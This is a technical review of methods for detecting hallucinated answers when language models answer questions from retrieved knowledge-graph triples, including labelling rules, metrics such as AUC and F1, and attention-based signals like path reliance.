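# Detecting hallucinated answers in question answering over knowledge graphs with signals from inside the language model

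## How language models answer from a knowledge graph, and how they go wrong

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things. Much of the research uses two public graphs, Freebase and Wikidata. Knowledge graph question answering means using such a graph to answer questions asked in ordinary language. In recent systems, other software fetches relevant facts and adds them to the prompt of a large language model, which then answers the question. These facts are meant to keep the model from inventing things, but they only partly prevent it. A small body of research, mostly from 2025 and 2026, therefore looks at how to detect answers that the supplied facts do not support. Some detectors use numbers recorded inside the model while it answers.

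### From question to answer

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple: one fact, written as head entity, relation, tail entity. Here are three triples about an invented film:

- (Harbour Lights, directed_by, Ana Ruiz)
- (Harbour Lights, starred_actor, Tom Vale)
- (Harbour Lights, release_year, 2001)

A user asks "Who directed Harbour Lights?" The correct answer is Ana Ruiz, and the model answers "Tom Vale". Later sections reuse this example.

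A whole graph is too large for a prompt, so a retriever first picks out a small part, called the retrieved subgraph. The retriever usually starts from the topic entity, the thing the question mentions (here the film), and follows links outwards. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) collects the topic entity's neighbours, then solves an optimisation problem to select a compact, connected piece relevant to the question. This leaves about 20 triples per question on WebQSP, a benchmark of real search queries over Freebase, and about 108 on PUGG, a Polish benchmark over Wikidata.

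Next, software writes the subgraph as text, because a language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, turn each triple into a short string like "Harbour Lights directed_by Ana Ruiz". They put 20 of these strings above the question and instruct the model to return only answer entities, each after the prefix "ans:". The model then generates its answer one token at a time.

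Most formatting choices matter less than whether the prompt contains the triples that lead from the question to the answer. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, varied the triples, their syntax, their order and the instruction across six models and 125 questions. The study scored answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the gold answer, the answer that the benchmark records as correct. Triple order had no measurable effect. Syntax mattered on questions that a single triple can settle, where the scores for seven formats spanned a range of 0.234, but very little on questions that need a chain of three, where the range was 0.036. When the prompt contained the triples leading to the answer, filling about half of it with facts about an unrelated entity changed the score by 0.003.

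An answer is faithful if it follows from the retrieved subgraph, whether or not it matches the gold answer. If the prompt contains the three triples above, "Ana Ruiz" is faithful and "Tom Vale" is not.

Language models still hallucinate when they are given retrieved triples. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, which introduced the LUCID detector, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people check the answers of three question-answering frameworks that put retrieved triples in the model's prompt. Across three benchmarks, an average of 29.65 percent of the answers contained a hallucination. A larger model helps somewhat. In the same paper, replacing a model of 7 billion parameters with one of 235 billion raised exact-match accuracy on the GrailQA benchmark from 69 to 77 percent under one of the frameworks.

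### Four routes to the same wrong answer

"Tom Vale" can come about in four ways, and the text of the answer is identical each time.

The retriever may have missed the needed triple. If the prompt holds only the actor and the release year, the right output is "unknown", and if the model answers anyway, the actor is the only person in the prompt it could name. Such misses are common. In Sawczyn and colleagues' test data, the subgraph contains at least one gold answer for 63.0 percent of WebQSP questions, 47.7 percent of PUGG questions, and 39.9 percent of questions in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a harder benchmark that adds conditions to WebQSP queries. When the subgraph contained no gold answer, the model declined to answer in 39 to 55 percent of cases and otherwise returned an entity from the subgraph, which had to be wrong.

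The model may also answer from parametric knowledge, which it stored in its weights during training, even when the directed_by triple is in the prompt. For example, the training text may mention Tom Vale beside the film's title far more often than Ana Ruiz. In Canedo's experiments, under a prompt that let the models add their own knowledge, replacing the correct subgraph with an unrelated one cut the score from 0.627 to 0.231. The remaining 0.231 came from memory, since the supplied facts were useless. When the prompt instead told the models to use only the provided facts, the score with the unrelated subgraph fell to 0.005.

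That result suggests the instruction helps models hold back when the prompt offers nothing useful. Models have more trouble when the prompt contradicts their stored knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) examines tasks in which the supplied passage alone should decide the answer. Every model scored lower when there was such a conflict, and the largest gap for GPT-5.2 was about 31 points. Those passages were prose, and Li and colleagues argue that bare triples are even more fragile because they lack prose's surrounding context and repetition.

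The model may also use the triples but follow the wrong relation, going from the film along starred_actor to Tom Vale. *Mindful-RAG* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) examines about 435 failures of a GPT-3.5 system on WebQSP and lists this among eight types of error. Asked where Andy Murray started playing tennis, the system picked the relation for his place of birth. In a subtler case from Zhu and colleagues, the question asked for a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The triples listed several sponsored events, one of which, MarketMakers, had the type "Business conference". The model followed the sponsorship relation correctly but skipped the one for type. It chose Dealmakers Expo, and its response gave the reason that "it sounds like a business-focused event".

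The graph itself can also be wrong or incomplete. If it wrongly contains (Harbour Lights, directed_by, Tom Vale), a model that answers "Tom Vale" has done what the prompt asked. Gaps are probably the more common problem. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, describe real graphs as often sparse, outdated and incomplete. When they deleted triples, the worst losses came from deleting those next to the answer. Stronger models do not fully make up for missing facts. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, removed 40 percent of the triples needed to answer each WebQSP question. Accuracy fell from 87.3 to 83.8 percent with GPT-5.5 and from 89.2 to 85.4 percent with Claude Opus 4.8, even though their system tries to predict the missing links.

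Gold answers can be wrong. An audit in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) judged only 52 percent of 100 sampled WebQSP answers and 49.33 percent of 300 sampled CWQ answers correct. A model can therefore give a true answer that doesn't match the gold answer.

Studies disagree about how often each failure occurs. El Khatib and Difallah sorted their system's wrong answers on the unmodified graph and found that in 84 to 86 percent of them, the retrieved chains of triples did not contain the correct answer. In the rest, the chains contained it but the model chose a different answer. Agrawal and colleagues attribute most failures to bad reasoning. The disagreement may partly reflect how the two studies classify errors. In both systems, a language model chooses which relations to explore during the search, so a wrong choice can keep the correct answer out of the prompt.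 Agrawal and colleagues would count that as a reasoning error, while El Khatib and Difallah would count it as a retrieval gap.

Sawczyn and colleagues' main pipeline avoids the overlap because its retriever finishes before the language model starts. In that pipeline, when the subgraph contained a gold answer, 39 to 43 percent of the returned answers were still hallucinated. Some of these may still be retrieval failures, because a subgraph could include Ana Ruiz (as the director of another film, say) without the triple that makes her the answer.

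A faithfulness detector checks the answer against the retrieved subgraph. It is mainly meant to catch answers that ignore a triple or use the wrong relation, where the evidence is in the prompt but the answer doesn't follow it. If retrieval missed the triple, a good detector should also flag "Tom Vale", because nothing in the subgraph supports him as director. It should flag "Ana Ruiz" for the same reason if the model only recalled her name from training. It can't catch an error that comes from a false triple, because an answer that repeats the triple is faithful. Catching that error requires a second source of facts. The main studies don't label answers by faithfulness alone, so their detectors learn a somewhat different target.

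### The parts of the model that the signals use

The language models in these studies are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise that vector layer by layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it picks "Ana" or "Tom" based on those probabilities.

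Each layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head divides its attention among tokens in shares that add up to 1, and a token's share is called its attention weight. As the model produces its answer, one head might put 0.5 on the tokens of the directed_by triple, 0.1 on those of the starred_actor triple, and the rest on the question and the instructions, while another head may divide its attention quite differently. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so any detector that reads its attention has to condense 1,024 such divisions for every token of the answer.

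The other part is the feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector without access to the other tokens. Following earlier work on the inner mechanisms of transformers, Li and colleagues treat the feed-forward layers as central to parametric knowledge and certain attention heads as the parts that bring in facts from the prompt. This division is a simplification, since both parts add to the same hidden state at every layer, but it suggests where to look when an answer is wrong. If the model answers "Tom Vale" even though the prompt contains the directed_by triple, attention may have gone to the wrong tokens, or the hidden states of the answer may bear little resemblance to the triples. A number that measures either of these is an internal signal.

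### The detection task and how to score it

Zhu and colleagues define hallucination detection as a function D(Q, S, R) of the question Q, the retrieved subgraph text S and the model's response R, which equals 1 if the response contains a hallucination and 0 if it does not. Most detectors produce a continuous score, which is converted to 0 or 1 using a threshold. Detectors that use internal signals also need the model's attention weights or hidden states, which companies that sell a model as an online service generally do not provide. Gold answers are used to train and test detectors but are not available in ordinary use.

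Suppose a detector checks 200 answers, 40 of them hallucinated. The base rate, the share of all answers that are hallucinated, is 20 percent. The detector flags 50 answers, and 30 of those are hallucinated. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. Its recall, the share of hallucinated answers that it catches, is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here.

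All of these except the base rate change with the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) does not, because it measures only how well the scores rank the answers. Pairing each of the 40 hallucinated answers with each of the 160 truthful ones gives 6,400 pairs. If the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 5,120 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

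Precision and F1 are hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated. Suppose a detector catches 30 of 40 hallucinated answers and raises false alarms on 20 of 160 truthful ones, which gives it a precision of 60 percent. If there are 760 truthful answers instead, the same detector, with the same recall and false alarm rate, still catches 30 hallucinated answers but raises 95 false alarms, and its precision drops to 24 percent. A high base rate raises both scores. In Sawczyn and colleagues' CWQ test data, 71.7 percent of the returned answers are hallucinated, so a rule that calls every answer hallucinated reaches an F1 of 83.5 out of 100.

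Recall can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens are under the model, as one baseline. On Llama-2-7B it caught 93 percent of the hallucinated answers, but only 15 percent of the answers it flagged were hallucinated, and its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

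## How answers are labelled truthful or hallucinated

Researchers need answers already labelled truthful or hallucinated to train or score a detector. The three main studies on knowledge graphs each use a different labelling rule, so an answer that counts as hallucinated in one can count as truthful in another. Their AUC and F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable.

### The three rules

Li and colleagues tested their detector, GGA (Graph Grounding and Alignment), on MetaQA, a benchmark of questions about films. GGA combines two internal signals with simple features of the answer's text. To label an answer, their software removes articles, punctuation and descriptive phrases, then counts the words that the answer shares with the gold answer. It labels the answer truthful if the two match exactly or if their overlap, expressed as an F1 score, is at least 0.3. Each answer's F1 score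 combines precision, the share of its words that occur in the gold answer, and recall, the share of the gold answer's words that occur in it.

Suppose the gold answer is "John Smith" and the model outputs "John Brown". One of the output's two words is in the gold answer, so precision is 0.5. One of the gold answer's two words is in the output, so recall is also 0.5. The F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, which is above the 0.3 threshold, so the wrong answer is labelled truthful. Many answers in a film benchmark are people's names, and a shared first name or surname is enough to cause this error when both names have two words.

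The rule can also label a correct answer hallucinated because it is long. In "The film Harbour Lights was directed by Ana Ruiz, who also wrote it", only 2 of the 12 words (leaving out the article) match the reference answer "Ana Ruiz", so the F1 is 0.29. Li and colleagues prompt the model for bare entity names, which should make such long answers rare.

An exact match always has an F1 of 1, so it would pass the 0.3 threshold without a separate exact-match condition. However, the paper describes the labels for training the detector as "SQuAD-style exact match" (SQuAD is a reading-comprehension benchmark). Taken literally, this makes "John Brown" truthful in the statistical analysis of the signals but hallucinated in the detector's training data. The wording may be loose, since the paper also calls its labelling in general "SQuAD-style evaluation".

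Zhu and colleagues, who built LUCID, had two human annotators label each response independently and a third expert settle disputes. They marked a response as hallucinated if it contained at least one factual statement that is "not supported by, or contradicts, objective facts ...". When necessary, they checked facts against sources such as Wikidata. The label covers the whole response, which can include several sentences of reasoning, so a response with a correct final answer is still labelled hallucinated if its reasoning contains a false statement.

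The wording doesn't settle how to label a correct answer that the subgraph doesn't support. For example, the prompt might lack the directed_by triple, but the model recalls "Ana Ruiz" from training. An annotator who requires support from either the facts or the subgraph would label this answer truthful, while one who requires support from both would label it hallucinated. The paper's formal definition suggests the answer is truthful, because it defines a hallucination as a statement "inconsistent with" the facts or the subgraph, and a missing triple doesn't make the answer inconsistent with the subgraph.

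Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of how consistently annotators apply a rule. It corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues write that they measured it but don't report the value, so it is hard to know how reliable their labels are or how often the third expert had to step in. They also excluded invalid responses, very large subgraphs, and cases where the computer ran out of memory while extracting attention weights. LUCID's scores are therefore weak evidence of how it performs on the largest subgraphs.

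Sawczyn and colleagues look each answer up in a list. Their detector, KG-Guard, judges proposed answers from the subgraph without access to the model's internals. In their main pipeline, the question-answering system can return only entities from the retrieved subgraph, so software can check directly whether a returned entity belongs to the gold set. With *â* for the returned entity and *A\** for the gold set, the label *y* is

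- *y* = 0 (truthful) if *â* is in *A\**
- *y* = 1 (hallucinated) otherwise.

An answer no longer gets partial credit for sharing part of a name with the benchmark answer, because John Smith and John Brown are separate entities. The rule tests whether the answer agrees with the benchmark, regardless of what the prompt contained.

The rules also differ in whether they label each answer separately or the whole response. A model asked "Who starred in Harbour Lights?" might return "Tom Vale, Ana Ruiz" when the gold answer is Tom Vale alone. KG-Guard's rule labels Vale truthful and Ruiz hallucinated. LUCID's annotators would label the whole response hallucinated. If GGA's software compares the whole list with the gold name, two of the four words match, the F1 is 0.67, and the response is labelled truthful.

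Much of this variety comes from differences in how much work labelling takes. Once a benchmark exists, software can label answers with almost no human effort. Sawczyn and colleagues had 33,206 labelled answers for training on CWQ alone, and Li and colleagues sampled 37,500 questions for training and validation. Labels for one system's answers can't simply be reused for another, because a different model or retriever produces different answers. Sawczyn and colleagues therefore relabelled the answers and trained a new detector for each set-up. For ordinary use without a gold set, they suggest having people judge the system's answers. This can be less work than listing every correct answer in the graph, though it may still require expert knowledge and evidence from beyond the subgraph.

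### Correct answers and faithful answers

An answer can be correct (true) without being faithful to the subgraph, or the reverse. In the table below, it is true that Ana Ruiz directed Harbour Lights.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The prompt contains (Harbour Lights, directed_by, Ana Ruiz), and the model answers "Ana Ruiz". | The prompt lacks that triple, and the model answers "Ana Ruiz" from memory. |
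| **Incorrect** | The graph wrongly contains (Harbour Lights, directed_by, Tom Vale), and the model answers "Tom Vale". | The prompt contains the true triple, but the model follows starred_actor and answers "Tom Vale". |

The next table applies the three rules to these four cases and adds two more. In one, the film has a second director, Leo Marsh, whom the graph lists but the gold set omits. In the other, the model names the wrong person, Ana Torres, who shares a first name with the right one.

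| Answer | Correct? | Faithful? | Word overlap of 0.3 | Human annotators | Gold-set lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana Ruiz", from the triple | yes | yes | truthful | truthful | truthful |
| "Ana Ruiz", from memory | yes | no | truthful | depends on the reading | truthful |
| "Leo Marsh", missing from the gold set | yes | yes | hallucinated | truthful | hallucinated |
| "Tom Vale", from a false triple | no | yes | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |
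| "Tom Vale", from the wrong relation | no | no | hallucinated | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| "Ana Torres" | no | no | truthful | hallucinated | hallucinated |

Whether a label is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. Marking the remembered "Ana Ruiz" truthful is correct if the detector only needs to identify true answers. If it is meant to check answers against the subgraph, the same label is wrong and limits the score the detector can reach. Nothing in the subgraph distinguishes a correct memory from a lucky guess. In KG-Guard's data, a remembered "Ana Ruiz" can be marked truthful only when she appears in the subgraph for some other reason, because the system cannot return entities from outside it.

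The case does not arise in GGA's data, where a correct answer always has support in the prompt because Li and colleagues always keep the triples on the shortest path between the question's entity and the gold answer. This makes their labels a cleaner measure of faithfulness, but it also excludes retrieval failures from the data.

Internal signals reflect how the model produced an answer, which none of the three labelling rules considers. Suppose the directed_by triple is in the prompt, but the model doesn't use it and produces "Ana Ruiz" from memory. The answer is correct and faithful, so all three rules label it truthful. Yet the model's attention may look much as it does when the model doesn't use the triple and gets the answer wrong. A detector that flags the answer because the triple went unused is therefore counted as raising a false alarm.

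The Leo Marsh case matters most for WebQSP and CWQ, where the audit described earlier judged only about half of the sampled gold answers correct. Both automatic rules inherit errors in the gold answers. LUCID's annotators could correct them, at least where they looked the facts up. If the benchmark's makers took their gold answers from the same graph that contains the false triple, the gold set will also contain "Tom Vale", and both rules will mark that wrong answer as truthful.

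### How much the labels can change a detector's score

Nobody has relabelled the GGA, LUCID and KG-Guard data under one another's rules. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It scored the same detectors twice, once with word-overlap labels and once with labels from a language model judge. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, answered questions without retrieved facts from three datasets that have no knowledge graph: NQ-Open (3,610 real search queries), TriviaQA (3,842 trivia questions) and SQuAD (4,150 questions, without their passages).

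Their overlap measure, ROUGE-L, is close to GGA's. ROUGE-L computes an F1 from the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order, but not necessarily next to each other, in both the model's answer and the gold answer. The threshold was also 0.3. For the other set of labels, GPT-4o-mini classified the model's answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, given the question and the gold answer. Refusals counted as hallucinations.

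The share of answers labelled correct depended heavily on the labelling method. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without examples in the prompt, 7.8 percent of its answers were correct by overlap and 39.0 percent by the judge. Most of the errors in the overlap labels came from long answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a full sentence giving the author and the year 1813. Its F1 was only about 0.15 because the gold answer was just "1813". Some wrong answers were also labelled correct, as in the John Brown case. For example, "23 episodes" passed although the gold answer was "24 episodes".

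The detectors' scores changed as well. The table gives the AUC averaged over the three question sets, again without examples in the prompt.

| Detector | What it uses | Llama, overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| LN-Entropy | token probabilities across several sampled answers | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
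| Semantic entropy | differences in meaning between sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | hidden states | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | hidden states | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | hidden states | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | number of tokens | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

On Mistral, every detector scored lower under the judge's labels. On Llama, the three detectors that use hidden states and the answer-length detector scored lower, while the other three improved slightly. The largest drop that the paper highlights is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9 percent, but that figure divides by the lower score, and the fall relative to the starting score is 31 percent.

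The last row of the table suggests why this happens. With overlap labels, answer length alone predicted the label better than all six detectors on both models. A long answer almost always has a low F1, whether or not it is right, and every response of more than 100 tokens fell below the threshold. A detector that tracks length can therefore predict the overlap label well without measuring whether the answer is correct. EigenScore and eRank correlate strongly with length, at between 0.76 and 0.89. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers up to four times, the detection AUC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no new information.

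Length is also a real signal to some extent, because answers that the judge marked wrong tended to be longer. When the prompt included five worked examples, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUC of 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral under the judge's labels. Semantic entropy did only somewhat better, at 0.773 and 0.732. EigenScore did better than average length on Llama (0.747) but worse on Mistral (0.694).

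This conclusion depends on the judge being better than word overlap. To check this, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, and they agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.799). The judge and the overlap rule each caught 95.7 percent of the answers that the people considered hallucinated. But the people agreed with only 40.1 percent of the overlap rule's hallucination labels, against 73.6 percent of the judge's. According to the appendix, the researchers deliberately chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so overlap would look better on ordinary answers. The figures don't fit that description, because if the methods had disagreed on every answer, their recalls would add up to 100 percent and could not both be 95.7. Either the sample included some agreements or there is an error in the results.

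Word overlap did better across all the answers given without examples. Its scores separated the answers that the judge labelled correct from the rest with an AUC of 0.878 on Llama and 0.825 on Mistral, higher than four other automatic metrics. Janiak and colleagues caution that they tested few models and datasets, that a long answer can be accurate, and that a language model used as a judge has its own biases.

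The distortion from length is probably milder for GGA. Its prompt asks for bare names, and worked examples of short answers narrowed the gap between the two kinds of label in most of Janiak and colleagues' comparisons. Some risk remains because an answer that wraps the right name in extra words can fail an exact match, and GGA's detector, which uses answer length as one of its surface features, can learn to flag the extra words. False matches such as "John Brown" are a bigger worry for short answers, and asking for brevity does not prevent them.

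### Refusals and doubt

Labelling rules must also cover cases where the model declines to answer. GGA's overlap rule labels "unknown" as hallucinated because it shares no words with the gold answer. Under LUCID's definition, "unknown" should not count as hallucinated, because it makes no factual statement. Sawczyn and colleagues exclude refusals, arguing that it is hard to define a hallucinated refusal when models are supposed to decline if they are uncertain.

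How refusals are treated substantially affects the base rate of hallucination on CWQ, where they make up 23.1 percent of the entries in the test data. The base rate is 71.7 percent with refusals left out, but it would be 78.2 percent if they were counted as hallucinated and 55.1 percent if they were counted as truthful.

Definitions of hallucination are no more consistent in the wider field. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted 91 papers from five major conferences by how they defined the term. It meant any factual error in 40 percent of the papers, only an error stated with confidence or made to sound plausible in 35 percent, a departure from the supplied text in 21 percent, and an inconsistency within one response in 4 percent. The team also surveyed 24 first authors on such papers, of whom 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination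 from uncertainty but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word for confident errors, and they tested what existing methods respond to. They put questions from TriviaQA and another factual benchmark, SimpleQA, to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, then repeated each one in up to 30 paraphrases and under varied instructions and sampling settings. This let them divide the questions that a model had first got wrong into three groups:

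- **Semantic illusion:** the model gives the right answer under at least one variation. If "Who was the director of Harbour Lights?" produces "Ana Ruiz", the earlier "Tom Vale" belongs here.
- **Confabulation:** the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model is never right, but it expresses doubt at least once.

They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average score to the expressed-uncertainty group (0.61, against 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions). When one of the instructions allowed the model to say it did not know, most confabulations moved into the expressed-uncertainty group, and confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent of the errors. The detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, though results varied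 widely between detectors.

Kim and colleagues conclude that such detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. This is somewhat too harsh, because they label a whole question as expressed uncertainty if the model shows doubt under any of the variations. The detectors saw only the original wording. If the model gave a confident wrong answer to that wording, a high score would be correct despite the question's label.

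The results are more encouraging for internal signals. The four methods that use the model's internal states caught confabulations more often than semantic illusions. They also did better on confabulations than methods that rely on doubt expressed in the answer or on differences between sampled answers. None of the questions came with retrieved facts, so a confabulation in this study probably means that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot recall it. Answering "Tom Vale" when the directed_by triple is in the prompt is a different failure.

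## Measuring attention to the path between question and answer

One way to detect hallucinations from attention is to compare how much of it goes to two groups of tokens. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) compares attention to the supplied text with attention to what the model has just written. GGA's path reliance divides the tokens more finely, separating the triples that link the question to the answer from everything else.

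### An earlier signal: attention to the supplied text

Chuang and colleagues started from the idea that a model may attend less to the supplied text when it hallucinates. For each head and each new token, they compute *C*, the average attention weight per token of supplied text, and *G*, the average per token generated so far. The lookback ratio is *C* / (*C* + *G*). If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a 100-token passage and 0.4 on five generated tokens, the averages are 0.006 and 0.08, so the ratio is about 0.07, even though the passage gets more attention in total.

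In Llama-2-7B this gives 1,024 ratios for every token, one per head. Chuang and colleagues average each ratio over a span of text and train a logistic regression, a classifier that learns one coefficient per head. Trained on answers to questions about documents, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.912 on held-out answers and 0.853 on news summaries. A classifier that used the hidden states of layer 28 did about as well (0.914 and 0.836). The task was easy because each span was either wholly truthful or wholly hallucinated. On summaries cut into eight-token windows, the lookback classifier's AUC fell to 0.661.

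The coefficients differed in sign, so more attention to the source went with truthful text for some heads and with hallucination for others. A classifier limited to the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign scored 0.828 on the summaries, compared with 0.754 for the 100 most positive heads and 0.744 for the 100 most negative. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negative heads keep the text consistent with itself. Path reliance averages all heads with equal weight, so such opposite tendencies can cancel out.

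### Computing path reliance

The Path Reliance Degree (PRD) of Li and colleagues gives each answer a single number. The same team renamed it Structural Shortcut Reliance in a follow-up, *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), but kept the formula. The calculation has five steps:

1. Find the entities in the question and the gold answer entities, and collect every triple on the shortest paths between them. The search ignores the direction of the links and stops after three steps.
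2. Mark the tokens of those triples in the prompt. Call the marked set *S* and the unmarked set *U*.
3. For each answer token, in each layer and head, add up the attention weights on *S* and, separately, those on *U*.
4. Subtract the second sum from the first.
5. Average the differences over all layers, heads and answer tokens.

With *L* layers, *H* heads per layer and *n* answer tokens, the formula is

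PRD = (1 / (*L* × *H* × *n*)) × Σ [*α*(*S*) − *α*(*U*)]

where *α*(*S*) and *α*(*U*) are the two sums from step 3, and Σ adds up the differences for every combination of layer, head and answer token. The result lies between −1 and 1.

In the Harbour Lights example, the question entity is the film and the gold answer is Ana Ruiz, so the path is the single triple (Harbour Lights, directed_by, Ana Ruiz). The model answers "Tom Vale". The table uses invented weights for a model with one layer and two heads, and treats each word of the answer as one token.

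| Answer token | Head | directed_by triple (marked) | starred_actor triple | Everything else | Marked minus unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Tom | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Vale | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Vale | 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

The differences add up to −1.60, and dividing by four gives a PRD of −0.40. If the model had answered "Ana Ruiz" and put an average of 0.7 of its attention on the directed_by triple, the PRD would have been 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

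The search in step 1 finds links between entities regardless of which relation the question asked about. If Ana Ruiz also wrote the film, the triple (Harbour Lights, written_by, Ana Ruiz) is an equally short path, so its tokens count too.

The formula may also measure attention one position too late. A transformer chooses each token at the position just before it, which is where *LEMON* (2026), a later paper on monitoring models through their attention, measures the lookback ratio. Li and colleagues define PRD at the positions of the answer tokens themselves. Read literally, their formula leaves out the attention at the end of the "ans:" prefix, where the model chooses "Tom", and includes the attention at "Vale", when the answer is already complete. Their software may shift the positions to correct for this, but their paper doesn't mention it.

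### Why attention to the path might signal a shortcut

Li and colleagues expect a high PRD to accompany hallucination, because a model that focuses on one short path may neglect the rest of the evidence. By this reasoning, the "Ana Ruiz" answer above, with a PRD of 0.40, is more likely to be hallucinated than "Tom Vale", with −0.40.

The idea comes from *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models follow a chain of clues or guess from familiar associations. Asked for someone who produced *Gardener of Eden* and acted in *J. Edgar*, GPT-3.5 correctly named Leonardo DiCaprio. When a chain of descriptions replaced the title *J. Edgar*, the model answered "Adam Sandler", perhaps because "Eden" suggests "Adam". Supplying the relevant facts did not help GPT-4, which scored 62.0 percent on a sample of five-step questions with the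 facts in the prompt and 61.9 percent on such questions without them.

In that study, a model takes a shortcut when it leaves the correct chain. PRD does nearly the opposite, treating high attention to the correct chain as the shortcut. The follow-up paper offers a better rationale, arguing that the path may trigger an answer by association, while the surrounding triples hold the conditions needed to check it. This makes sense for a question with several conditions. In the PLS Inc. case, for example, a path from the company to the right conference can leave out the triple for its type, which the model skipped.

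The argument is much weaker for the questions Li and colleagues used to develop PRD, which each need only one step in the graph. The film's release year can't confirm or refute an answer to "Who directed Harbour Lights?", for example. The directed_by triple fully answers the question, so a model that attends to the path is attending to the correct answer.

Research on other tasks gives little support for the expected direction. On *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, attention to the correct option correlated positively with answering correctly (r = 0.34). A model can also attend to the right place and be wrong. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) had models judge whether a letter matched the one a set number of steps earlier. When they missed a true match, the heads that normally locate the earlier letter were attending elsewhere only 7 to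 16 percent of the time. In the other misses, the error arose in what those heads passed on or in later layers. Such errors could explain why hallucinated answers have a PRD as high as truthful ones, but not a higher one.

Li and colleagues found a slightly higher average PRD among hallucinated answers. Their definition of PRD allows it to partly measure something other than reliance on a shortcut, which could explain the difference.

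### The path comes from the gold answer

Step 1 requires the gold answer, which a system in ordinary use doesn't have. Yet Li and colleagues describe their detector as working "without requiring any labeled answers". This is true in the narrow sense that the trained detector doesn't compare an answer's text with the gold answer. But it needs the correct entity to compute PRD for a new question, and anyone who has that entity can check the answer directly.

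The gold answer also affects which other triples go into the prompt. After the path triples, Li and colleagues fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring neighbouring triples. A triple gets three points for containing an entity on the path, two for containing a question entity and two for containing a gold answer entity. The follow-up paper calls its subgraphs "oracle" and explains that they separate the model's use of knowledge from errors in retrieval. The results therefore don't show how the detector would perform with a real retriever.

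The formula gives a PRD of −1 if the retriever misses the directed_by triple, because there are then no marked tokens. Under the shortcut hypothesis, this value indicates the lowest possible risk of hallucination, although the answer is very likely to be wrong.

An obvious fix is to draw the path to the model's own answer instead. Li and colleagues don't test this, so the effects described here are inferred from the definition. For a correct answer that names every gold entity, PRD stays the same because the two paths are identical. For "Tom Vale", the marked triple becomes (Harbour Lights, starred_actor, Tom Vale). With the weights in the table, the average attention on that triple is 0.5, and PRD rises from −0.40 to 0.00.

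The score now reflects how much the model attended to the triples connecting the film to the model's answer. A low value might suggest that the name came from memory, and a high value that the model took it from the graph. A high value couldn't show whether the model followed the right relation, since a model that reads "Tom Vale" off the starred_actor triple would score as high as one that reads "Ana Ruiz" off the directed_by triple. Some answers would have no path, such as "unknown" or a name that isn't in the subgraph. A detector trained on paths to gold answers would have to be retrained, and the sign of the relationship between the score and hallucination could reverse.

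Other detectors avoid the problem. KG-Guard, from Sawczyn and colleagues, evaluates each entity that the system returned. LUCID, from Zhu and colleagues, records attention to every entity and relation in the subgraph without singling out a path.

### How much attention reaches the path

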